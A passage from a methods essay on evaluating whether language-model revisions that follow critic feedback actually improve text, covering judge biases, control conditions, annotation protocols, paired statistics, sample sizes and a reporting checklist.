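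Annotators can easily miss such damage. The two people who checked fixes for Don-Yehiya and colleagues said they couldn't guarantee that the revisions had introduced no new errors, because the answers were so detailed and varied. Revisions with a 96% follow rate can therefore still contain errors that nobody found. Annotators can spot literal compliance by reading the passage the critic complained about, but to find damage they have to compare the rest of the text with the original.

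### Improvement that needed no feedback

A text can also get better when the reviser ignores the feedback or never sees it. In Scheurer and colleagues' 2023 study, revisions made without feedback were usually better than their drafts, but most didn't address the critic's main point, so many of the improvements must have come from other changes.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at what those other changes might be. They took pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error, and had a model classify the main kind of improvement in each version. Feedback led to a larger share of improvements in facts, completeness and logic, and a smaller share in tone, concision and formatting.

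A reviser given a specific request may focus on that request, while one given no feedback can make whatever improvements it finds easiest. Including a no-feedback revision as a control can detect this effect. But if the control does well, that doesn't show the feedback was useless, because the two revisions may have improved different things.

### Judges who reward something else

Sometimes a revision improves what the critic cared about, but the judge gives more weight to another quality. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed their judge original answers beside copies that were almost identical except for a planted error, and it chose the original in 97% to 99% of pairs, depending on the type of error. But when it compared two full revisions, only one of which had fixed the error, it chose the corrected one just 55% of the time.

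The researchers conclude that the judge favours changes of style. That probably explains part of the drop, but the errors in the second set may also be harder to notice, because it contains only errors that the reviser could not fix without help.

Length may also distract judges. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators often preferred the longest revision, though perhaps because it contained more of the missing information. To separate the two explanations, a judge could compare texts of different lengths that contain the same facts. Extra information couldn't then explain a preference for the longer text.

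### When the evaluator shares the critic's taste

Shared taste can hide the gap between following feedback and improving the text, which the other causes leave visible. If a critic's feedback reflects preferences that the evaluator shares, a revision that follows it will score higher even if other readers see no improvement.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated this with research papers. Model reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10 and wrote reviews. A model then used those reviews to revise the low-scoring papers, and the reviewers scored the revised versions. The papers were 100 by human authors and 100 written by models on matching topics.

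| Reviewer | Human-written papers, before and after | Model-written papers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 → 5.29 | 5.37 → 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.21 → 5.47 | 5.73 → 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.77 → 6.04 | 5.65 → 5.92 |

Scores rose by about 0.3 points in most cases. Some of the rise may be luck, because Li and colleagues revised only papers that had scored low. A second review of the unrevised papers would show how much of the rise is luck.

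Two annotators then checked whether the revisions in 22 pairs of papers had dealt with the reviewers' complaints. GPT-5 had picked out the complaints that appeared in reviews of the original but not in reviews of the revision, and Li and colleagues had set aside 56 that new wording couldn't resolve, such as requests for more experiments. The annotators found that the revisions had addressed 81 of the remaining 174, or 47%.

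Li and colleagues consider this consistent with the higher scores. But the check covered only complaints that the reviewers had dropped, and more than half of those were still valid, so a dropped complaint is poor evidence that the reviser fixed the fault. The 47% is also not a follow rate for the whole review, because it excludes every complaint that the reviewers repeated.

Other results suggest that the reviewers were rewarding model-written prose. When a model polished 40% of a human-written paper while preserving its content, with no review to follow, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as the revised papers gained. All three reviewers also preferred the model-written papers on average, even though those were shorter and the model had predicted their experimental results instead of running the experiments.

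People did not share this preference. In the 15 pairs where the reviewers most strongly favoured the model-written paper, human judges chose the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the model's in 10. These judgements are too few to show that people prefer human papers, but they don't support the reviewers' scores.

The reviewers also seemed to mark down certain subjects. Papers about the failures, risks or biases of models scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers about new methods that had received the same scores from human reviewers. A reviser that closely followed such a reviewer's feedback might make a paper more like those the reviewer scores highly while weakening its contribution.

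*APRES* provides the outside check that these scores lack. Zhao and colleagues had models search for criteria that predict how often a paper will be cited. A model then scored papers on these criteria and wrote feedback, and another model revised the text, with instructions not to alter the results. Researchers and engineers who had or were studying for relevant doctorates compared 364 revised papers with their originals, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair.

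| People who preferred the revision | Papers |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 174 |
| 2 of 3 | 113 |
| 1 of 3 | 65 |
| None | 12 |

For 287 papers (79%), most judges preferred the revision, so model-guided revision can improve human judgments of a paper as well as model scores. But Zhao and colleagues didn't ask the judges whether the reviser had followed the feedback, or show them papers revised without the feedback. The system's own scores rose much less when the reviser worked without the special criteria (1.2 points against 3.3 for borderline papers), but this comparison is circular because the scores are based on the same criteria.

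The two studies are compatible, because a reviser could leave half of a reviewer's dropped complaints unresolved and still make the paper easier to read. Zhao and colleagues say that model feedback focuses on surface matters such as writing style, and that authors also need deeper technical advice.

An evaluator can share the reviser's blind spots too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of answers by a smaller model, where only one answer in each pair had fixed a planted error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix that error in its own revision without feedback, but 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. Some errors may be hard for any model to notice, but the result is still a reason to use judges from outside the revision loop. If their preferences differ sharply from the original evaluator's, a likely cause is that the evaluator and the reviser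 share the same tastes or gaps in knowledge.

### Does a better judge give better feedback?

Using a more accurate judge as the critic might solve several of these problems. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that assess answers more accurately are also more useful. They used open-ended questions about medicine and science, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. They counted a judge as accurate if its verdicts matched those of three stronger models.

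Most of the experiments used the judge's scores to train small models. Scores from 0 to 10 led to better models than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they led to better models in 7 of 8, even though the judge was less accurate with the 0–10 scale in all four settings. Training compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when the judge gives them all the same score. A finer scale produces fewer ties. The advantage was small, at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

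In other tests, the judge's accuracy matched its usefulness for training more closely. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best trained models in 12 of 16. Having the judge assess all the criteria at once made it less accurate in seven of eight settings and usually led to worse models. An accurate judge is therefore often useful for training, but accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this.

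Zhang and colleagues separately tested using the judge to write feedback. The judge read an answer and its criteria, then chose one to three general faults from a list of eight, such as missing steps or unsupported claims. It then wrote feedback based on these faults without seeing the criteria. After one revision, scores from a separate model judge rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points.

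Feedback from Qwen3-30B led to larger gains than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B every time. But the researchers did not measure Qwen3-30B's accuracy as a judge, so this doesn't show that the more accurate judge gave the better feedback. They also compared the revisions only with the first answers, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

Judging answers and critiquing them are likely different skills. A judge with a list of criteria can notice that an answer omits the correct dose of a drug without being able to explain how to calculate it. A critic who knows the subject can supply the missing step, even if it is bad at judging which of two complete answers is better.

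### The user's authority

Some of these "failures" may also not be failures. When users know what they want, doing as they ask is valuable in itself, regardless of a general quality score. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Other readers might prefer the original recipe, but it is no use to this user.

Such requests are common. Only 48% of the feedback the researchers found in real conversations passed their filter for criticism that would apply to anyone. A human annotator checked a sample of the filter's decisions and agreed with 86% of them. The other 52% of the feedback may include unclear or unhelpful comments as well as personal preferences, but an evaluation that leaves it out will miss much of what users ask for. A judge who doesn't know about a user's request will also undervalue revisions that satisfy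 it.

The objection is strong when the request concerns taste, length, tone or audience. If an author wants a plain ending and annotators prefer a dramatic one, the annotators' preference is a poor reason to overrule the author. Writers may also care about keeping control of their work. Rashkin and colleagues prefer models that give advice over models that rewrite the text, because advice lets the writer decide what to change.

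It is weaker when the request concerns facts. The editor of the bridge summary may leave out the bus route, but a statement that people on foot can't cross would be false even if the editor asked for it. Readers who rely on the summary need it to be accurate, whatever the editor wants.

Someone who asks for a revision does not necessarily want every change that results from it. In Xu and colleagues' study, a researcher asked for a shorter answer but did not want to lose the explanation of gradient descent.

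Most of the experiments give the objection little support, because the critic was a model or a hired annotator with no personal stake in the text. A model's request is worth following only if it improves the text or helps someone get what they want. With a real user, a lower general score may be acceptable. If a user asks for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, removing the parmesan is a successful revision even if most people would prefer the dish with it. But the request doesn't justify dropping the cooking time as well.

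## How to design an evaluation that measures both

Evaluators can keep most of these causes apart by asking different people different questions about the same revisions. This protocol works for any text that readers can check against a source:

1. Collect drafts like those the reviser will handle in practice, including good ones, and have the critic write feedback on each.
2. Split the feedback into single requests.
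3. Have people judge whether each request is sound, before any revision exists.
4. Have the same model revise every draft three times: with the real feedback, with no feedback, and with feedback written for another draft.
5. Have one group of people compare the versions for quality without seeing the feedback.
6. Have another group judge whether each revision meets each request.
7. Check a random sample of the content that no request touched.

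One person can do several of these jobs, but not for the same draft, because answering one question can influence the next answer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers judge legal documents, cites evidence of halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression of a text affects their ratings of individual criteria.

Using a checklist may also change how people judge quality. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which assessors compared answers from two research systems. When they compared the answers as wholes, they strongly preferred one system, although the other covered more of the required facts. In a second batch, assessors first listed the facts that a good answer needed, and the preference reversed. The reversal could be due to chance or to the different topics in the second batch, but keeping checklists away from the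 people who judge quality is an easy way to avoid the risk.

### Splitting the feedback

Suppose the critic of the bridge summary writes: "Say the council is closing the bridge to cars, and when. Nobody can cross on foot either. It reads a bit flat." This contains four requests:

1. Say that the council will close the bridge to cars.
2. Give the date of the closure.
3. Say that people on foot can't cross.
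4. Make the writing livelier.

Two changes count as separate requests if a reviser could make one and not the other. The third request is false and the fourth is vague, but both stay on the list because the people who judge soundness will assess them. The instruction to the person splitting the feedback could be: "List every change the feedback asks for, one per line, in words that make sense on their own. Include changes you disagree with."

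The list of requests has to be final before anyone reads the revisions. Otherwise the person writing it may unintentionally define the requests to fit what the reviser did. It also helps to have two people each split the same 30 or so pieces of feedback into requests and settle their differences before the main work starts.

### Wording for each question

| Job | What people see | Question | Answers |
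|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The source and two versions, called A and B, in random order | "Which version would you rather print?" Then, for each version: "Could we print it as it is?" | A, B, equally good, equally poor; then yes or no |
| Following | The source, the draft, one revision and one request | "Does the revision do what this request asks, whether or not it was a good idea? Copy the passage that shows this." | Met, partly met, not met |
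| Soundness | The source, the draft and one request | "Suppose a careful editor made this change and no other. Would the text be better for its readers?" | Better, no real difference, worse, can't tell |
| Regressions | The source, one correct statement from the draft, and one revision | "Is this statement still in the revision, and still right?" | Intact, weakened, wrong, missing |

The quality question has two kinds of tie so that evaluators can see when both versions fail. It asks people to choose between texts because they seem to do this quickly and fairly well. Yang and colleagues had a model write legal documents at three levels of quality. When lawyers compared two documents directly, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% when they scored each document against a list of criteria. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes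 for a scoring. The better documents were usually longer, which explains part of the advantage.

When annotators judge whether a revision followed the feedback, the copied passage lets a second person check their answer in seconds. Annotators also need a rule for revisions that meet a request only literally. For example, a revision that says only that "the council is also planning a closure" should count as "partly met". The annotators judge all three revisions against the real requests, without knowing how each was produced. This shows how often a reviser makes the requested changes without being asked.

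To check for regressions, someone lists the correct statements in the draft that none of the requests concern, and a program picks five at random for annotators to look for in the revision. If a draft has 20 such statements and the revision loses one, the sample will include it only 25% of the time. If the revision loses three, the sample will include at least one of them 60% of the time. Sampling gives a good estimate of the damage across many drafts, but it can't show that a particular revision lost nothing. Annotators should also check a few of the new statements in each revision, since a reviser can invent facts without removing any. If a request was to shorten the text, they should say whether readers would miss what was cut.

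### Order, length and expertise

Random order protects against a habit of choosing the text on the left. This habit seems weak in people. Professional translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study gave similar scores to translations wherever they appeared on the screen. Model judges are less consistent. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 of them and found that, on average, they kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two texts swapped places.

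Order may matter more when the texts are long and people must finish one before starting the other. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 keen readers compare human and machine translations of novel openings, each about 8,000 words long. Two people read each opening, one starting with the human translation and the other with the machine translation. They rated each version separately before comparing the two.

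The readers tended to prefer the version they believed was human, though they identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases. Other judges may be much better at this, since *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that these frequent users detect machine-written text accurately. If a person wrote the draft and a model revised it, such judges may recognize the revision despite the neutral labels. Evaluators can ask judges at the end to guess which text was the revision, and report how often they were right. Comparing two revisions by the same model largely avoids the problem.

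Length is harder to deal with. People chose the longer text in 60.2% of *PRIMEAPE*'s comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length using 300 pairs in which lawyers had picked the better document 70.3% of the time. They had the model write the weaker document again, making it longer than the better one. The same lawyers then picked the better document only 43.7% of the time. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so this result doesn't necessarily show a bias. But feedback often asks for additions, so revisions made with it may win partly because they are longer. The best protection is to give every condition the same word limit. Dropping pairs of unequal length afterwards is worse, because the remaining pairs may be those where the feedback changed little.

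The choice of judges can reverse a result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had judges compare pairs of short passages in the style of famous authors, one by a trained writer and one by a model. The 28 judges from graduate writing programmes strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for the model's text, where 1 means no preference. The 516 general readers with a college education preferred the model's text, with an odds ratio of 1.82. The judges from writing programmes also agreed with each other about quality much more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08.

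The right judges depend on the purpose of the text. A newspaper summary needs judges who resemble the newspaper's readers, while a legal document needs lawyers. If an evaluation uses both general readers and experts, researchers should report their ratings separately, because if the groups have opposite preferences, the average won't reflect either group's view.

### The case against telling judges which version is new

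*Annotation and Classification of Sentence-level Revision Improvement* (Afrin and Litman, 2019) shows how difficult it can be to judge whether a revision improves even a single sentence. Seven online workers labelled each of 940 revised sentences "Better" or "NotBetter", and the majority label was used. The sentences came from ArgRewrite, a collection of essay drafts by 60 non-expert writers. Under the guidelines, a sentence is better if, for example, it adds information that strengthens the claim, is more precise, or is easier to understand.

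The majority chose "Better" for 784 of the revisions, or 83.4%, but agreement was slight, with a kappa of 0.20. Kappa rose only to 0.26 when Afrin and Litman kept just the revisions on which at least five workers agreed. As in the first section's example, kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same. The workers also saw the sentences without their paragraphs. When one writer added "Also" to the start of a sentence, the workers split four to three because they couldn't see whether it followed from the text before it.

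Afrin and Litman told the workers which sentence was the revision. They acknowledged that this could bias the labels but wanted to imitate teachers, who know which draft is which. That is reasonable for a tool that helps teachers, but it is a serious weakness when measuring improvement, because people expect revisions to be improvements. Nobody can tell how much of the 83.4% comes from that expectation. Afrin and Litman could have measured its effect by hiding which sentence was the revision in a random half of the pairs.

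Agreement this low also affects how many judges each text needs. If we treat kappa as the correlation *r* between two people's answers, the reliability of an average over *k* people is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For *r* = 0.2, seven people give a still modest 0.64. An evaluator who wants only an average win rate should spend the money on more drafts with one judge each. But to learn whether the same revisions both followed the feedback and improved the text, the evaluator needs a dependable answer for each revision, so several judges per revision are worth paying for.

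### Three conditions

The no-feedback control shows what the reviser can do alone, but the reviser gets neither the advice nor any sign that the draft has faults. Another control, in which the reviser gets feedback written for a different text, helps separate the effect of the advice from the effect of knowing that the draft has faults.

For this condition, a program gives each draft the feedback for a different draft of the same kind. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a similar test, which compared each model-written review with human reviews of a different paper from the same broad field. If the model's comments were generic, they would match the wrong paper's reviews nearly as well as the right one's. *iFlip* (2026), a study of revised examples for testing classifiers, includes both a version without feedback and one with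 random feedback.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Real feedback beats both others, which are about equal | The specific advice helps |
| Real and swapped feedback are equal, and both beat none | Any criticism makes the reviser work harder, or the critic's advice is generic |
| Real feedback beats none, and none beats swapped | The specific advice helps, and the reviser also obeys advice that doesn't fit |
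| All three are equal | The feedback doesn't affect quality, or the study is too small |

In the third case, the gap between real and swapped feedback exaggerates the value of the advice, because the swapped feedback did harm. Comparing real feedback with no feedback is fairer. Annotators should also judge how often the reviser carried out the swapped requests, because a reviser that tries to add a bus diversion to a summary about a school merger will probably follow a bad critic's advice too.

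Some advice is still useful when it is swapped to a different text. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) gives an example from an undergraduate course: "Be sure to explain the general idea of both positive and negative externalities." That could help with any essay on the topic. If many comments are like this, real and swapped feedback will perform alike even though the advice is good.

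The two sets of feedback should also be similar in style and length. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) varies the tone, format and amount of detail in feedback on translations while keeping the score, main issue and main recommendation the same. Swapping feedback between drafts matches the style and average length, as long as one critic wrote all the feedback. Apart from the feedback, the instruction to the reviser should be identical in all three conditions.

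### Why followed and unfollowed edits aren't comparable

The difference in success rate between revisions that followed the feedback and revisions that ignored it can be a wrong estimate of the effect of following the feedback, and can even have the wrong sign.

Suppose 100 drafts are good apart from one small fault, such as a wrong bus number. Another 100 are poor and have a serious fault, such as a muddled account of events. The feedback on each draft makes one request, which is to correct that fault. The reviser corrects 90 of the small faults but only 30 of the serious ones. Correcting a small fault often makes no difference to readers, whereas almost any rewriting improves a poor draft. The table shows how many revisions are better than their drafts.

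| | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Small fault, good draft | 36 of 90 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Serious fault, poor draft | 24 of 30 (80%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| All drafts | 60 of 120 (50%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |

Within each kind of draft, following the request raises the success rate by 10 points. Across all drafts, however, the revisions that followed the request have a success rate 15 points lower than those that didn't, because most of them had only a small fault to correct. With other numbers, the same problem could make following the request look far more valuable than it is. Comparing similar drafts helps, but a fault can be easy or hard to correct for reasons that nobody recorded.

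Medical researchers face this problem when patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* warns that patients who keep to a treatment are not a random sample, and that what makes them keep to it may also affect their health. The standard solution is to compare all patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it.

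Human writers can't unread feedback, so a study of them has to assign feedback at random. A model allows a better comparison because it can revise the same draft with and without feedback. Both comparisons are fair, but they measure only the effect of receiving feedback, not the effect of following it. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* makes the same distinction between the effect of offering a treatment and the effect of taking part in it. Receiving feedback could have little effect because the advice was poor, the reviser ignored good advice, or the reviser would have made the change anyway.

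In the 2023 summary study, feedback raised the share of revisions that dealt with the critic's main point by 18.8 percentage points and the win rate by 4.5 points. If feedback affects quality only by getting that point addressed, and never discourages a reviser from addressing it, then addressing the point raised the win rate by about 24 points (4.5 / 18.8) in the revisions that addressed it only because of the feedback. The first assumption is doubtful, because feedback can also change how the reviser treats the rest of the text.

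Measuring directly how following a request affects quality requires controlling which requests are followed. An editor can carry out one request in a copy of the draft, and the quality judges can compare that copy with the original. This comparison also checks the soundness ratings. A cheaper option is to withhold a random half of the requests from the reviser. Comparing how often the reviser makes the withheld changes and the requested ones shows how much asking for a change raises the chance of getting it, across every kind of request.

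### Analysing the results

The first results to publish are cross-tables, one for each condition. The rows record whether the revision met all, some or none of the requests, and the columns record whether it was better than the draft, tied with it or worse. A second set of tables, covering only the drafts whose requests were all sound, shows how the reviser performs when the critic is right.

The next step is to compare conditions draft by draft. Suppose 500 drafts each have one revision with feedback and one without, and judges compare each revision with its draft, with no ties:

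| | Control beats the draft | Control loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision with feedback beats the draft | 248 | 72 | 320 |
| Revision with feedback loses | 49 | 131 | 180 |
| Total | 297 | 203 | 500 |

The win rates are 64.0% and 59.4%. If we treat them as coming from separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +11 points. But 379 drafts had the same result both times and say nothing about which condition is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 121:

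z = (72 − 49) / √(72 + 49) = 23 / 11 = 2.09

A value beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, and the paired interval runs from about 0.3 to 8.9 points. The paired analysis therefore detects a difference that an unpaired analysis of the same judgements would miss. Statistical programs offer several versions of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that this simple version and one called mid-p detect real differences more often than the "exact conditional" version.

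The calculation assumes one judgement per revision. When several people judge each draft, or each draft has several requests, the evaluator can resample by source text:

1. Draw as many source texts as there are in the study, at random, allowing repeats.
2. For each one drawn, take all its revisions, requests and judgements together.
3. Calculate the difference between the conditions.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

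Resampling individual judgements would make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason, and cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. With only a few judges, the procedure should resample the judges too. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for McNemar's test, resampling in groups, and correcting for multiple comparisons. The correction matters here because comparing three conditions in pairs takes three tests, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

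### How many drafts?

The number of drafts depends mostly on the size of the difference the study has to detect. For two independent groups, the number of judgements in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 is for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that a study of this size would find a real difference of this size four times out of five. For the win rates of 63.9% and 59.4% in the 2023 summary study, the calculation is

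n = 7.85 × (0.2307 + 0.2412) / 0.045² ≈ 1,830

The study would have needed about 1,800 independent judgements per condition. With 500, it had only about a 31% chance of finding a difference this small, if we ignore the pairing. Detecting the difference in follow rate, 49.6% against 30.8%, requires just 103 judgements per condition. A study can be large enough to show that a reviser followed the feedback but far too small to show whether the text improved.

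Pairing reduces the number. Let *d* be the share of drafts on which exactly one of the two revisions beats the draft, and let δ be the difference in win rate. The number of drafts is then

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

| Share of drafts with different results (*d*) | Correlation between the two results | Drafts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0 | 1,830 |
| 38% | 0.2 | 1,470 |
| 29% | 0.4 | 1,100 |
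| 19% | 0.6 | 740 |

Each draft needs two judgements, one for each revision. At a correlation of 0.4, the total is 2,200 judgements, compared with 3,660 without pairing. A pilot of 50 to 100 drafts gives a rough value for *d*. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains how to enter that value in G*Power, a free program.

Judges can also directly compare the revision made with feedback to the control. This can reveal a difference between the two even when both easily beat a poor draft. If judges must choose one, about 780 pairs are enough to tell a 55% win rate from an even split, and about 190 are enough for a 60% win rate.

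Extra judges add less information than extra drafts, because judgements of the same draft tend to be correlated. If three people judge each of 600 drafts and their answers have a correlation of 0.4, the 1,800 judgements provide only as much information as 1,800 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or 1,000, independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of feedback on computer code, had a similar problem. The researchers planned its size by counting pairs of results and collected 468 per model, but these came from just 36 tasks. They therefore reported the smallest effects the study could detect. For one model, that was 34.9 points, so a measured effect of 27.6 points was inconclusive.

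Any evaluator with a limited budget can do the same. A study with 200 drafts and a *d* of 29% can reliably detect only differences of about 10.5 points or more. If such a study finds no significant difference, the feedback could still have helped by 5 points.

### When a model judge can take over

Models are best suited to judging whether a revision meets a single request, because the question is narrow and the model can quote its evidence. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that good agreement on planted errors doesn't carry over to real feedback, so evaluators have to check the model's judgments on the same kind of text and feedback as in the main study.

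Because most answers are "met", a random sample for this check would contain few failures. A better method is to sample the judge's yes and no answers separately. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 requests as met and rejects 100. People who can't see the verdicts check all 100 rejections and 100 random acceptances. They find that 20 of the rejected requests were in fact met and that five of the accepted ones were not. The corrected follow rate is

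(900 × 0.95 + 20) / 1,000 = 87.5%

The 95% interval runs from about 84% to 91%. The evaluator should repeat this for each condition, because a judge may be more lenient when a revision repeats the feedback's wording. Two people should check some of the same requests, since we can't expect a judge to agree with people more often than two people agree with each other.

If a model judge compares the texts, researchers should show it each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Consistent answers to a repeated question don't rule out an effect of order. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model made the same choice in 98.6% of cases when researchers repeated an identical question, but it changed its choice about 9% of the time when they swapped the two options.

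People should still judge overall quality. In Ferstler and colleagues' study, readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages, while every automatic measure, including model judges, rated the machine translation higher. A model judge is useful for a pilot, or for narrowing many versions of a prompt to the few that people will judge. It can replace people in the main comparison only if it reproduces their preference between the conditions on a sample large enough to detect the difference.

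Two kinds of planted pairs can check the whole procedure, whether the judges are people or models. One kind should contain two revisions made in the same condition, and each should win about half the time. The other should contain a good text and a copy with a known serious error, and attentive judges should reject the copy.

### Reporting checklist

Software can do some of the record-keeping. *PANEL* (2026) is a free platform for human evaluations that exports the conditions, texts, questions and consent wording as one package. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) includes a completed form about its human evaluation, which states that there were five paid experts and that the statistical power was only 0.33. Readers need to know such weaknesses as well as the results. A report on a revision study should give:

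- **Drafts.** Where they came from, how many there were, and what share already had no important faults.
- **Models.** The exact critic and reviser, every prompt, the number of revisions per draft, and how the researchers chose among them.
- **Requests.** The splitting rule, the number of requests per draft, and the share that annotators judged sound.
- **Conditions.** What the reviser received in each one, and the average length of the revisions.
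- **Judges.** How many there were, their expertise and pay, and what each group could and couldn't see.
- **Questions.** The full wording, all the possible answers, and how ties and partly met requests count.
- **Blinding.** How the order was set, and how often judges guessed which text was the revision.
- **Follow rate.** The figure per request and per revision, including the rate at which the control met the same requests.
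- **Cross-table.** Following against quality for the same revisions, in each condition.
- **Regressions.** How many untouched statements annotators checked, and how many were weakened, wrong or missing.
- **Agreement.** Kappa and the raw percentage for each question, with the share of each answer.
- **Uncertainty.** Paired differences with intervals that allow for several judgements per source text, and the smallest difference the study could detect.
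- **Model judges.** Which questions they answered, their errors in each condition, and how often their verdict changed with the order.
- **Data.** Every draft, piece of feedback, revision and individual judgement, as far as consent and copyright allow.
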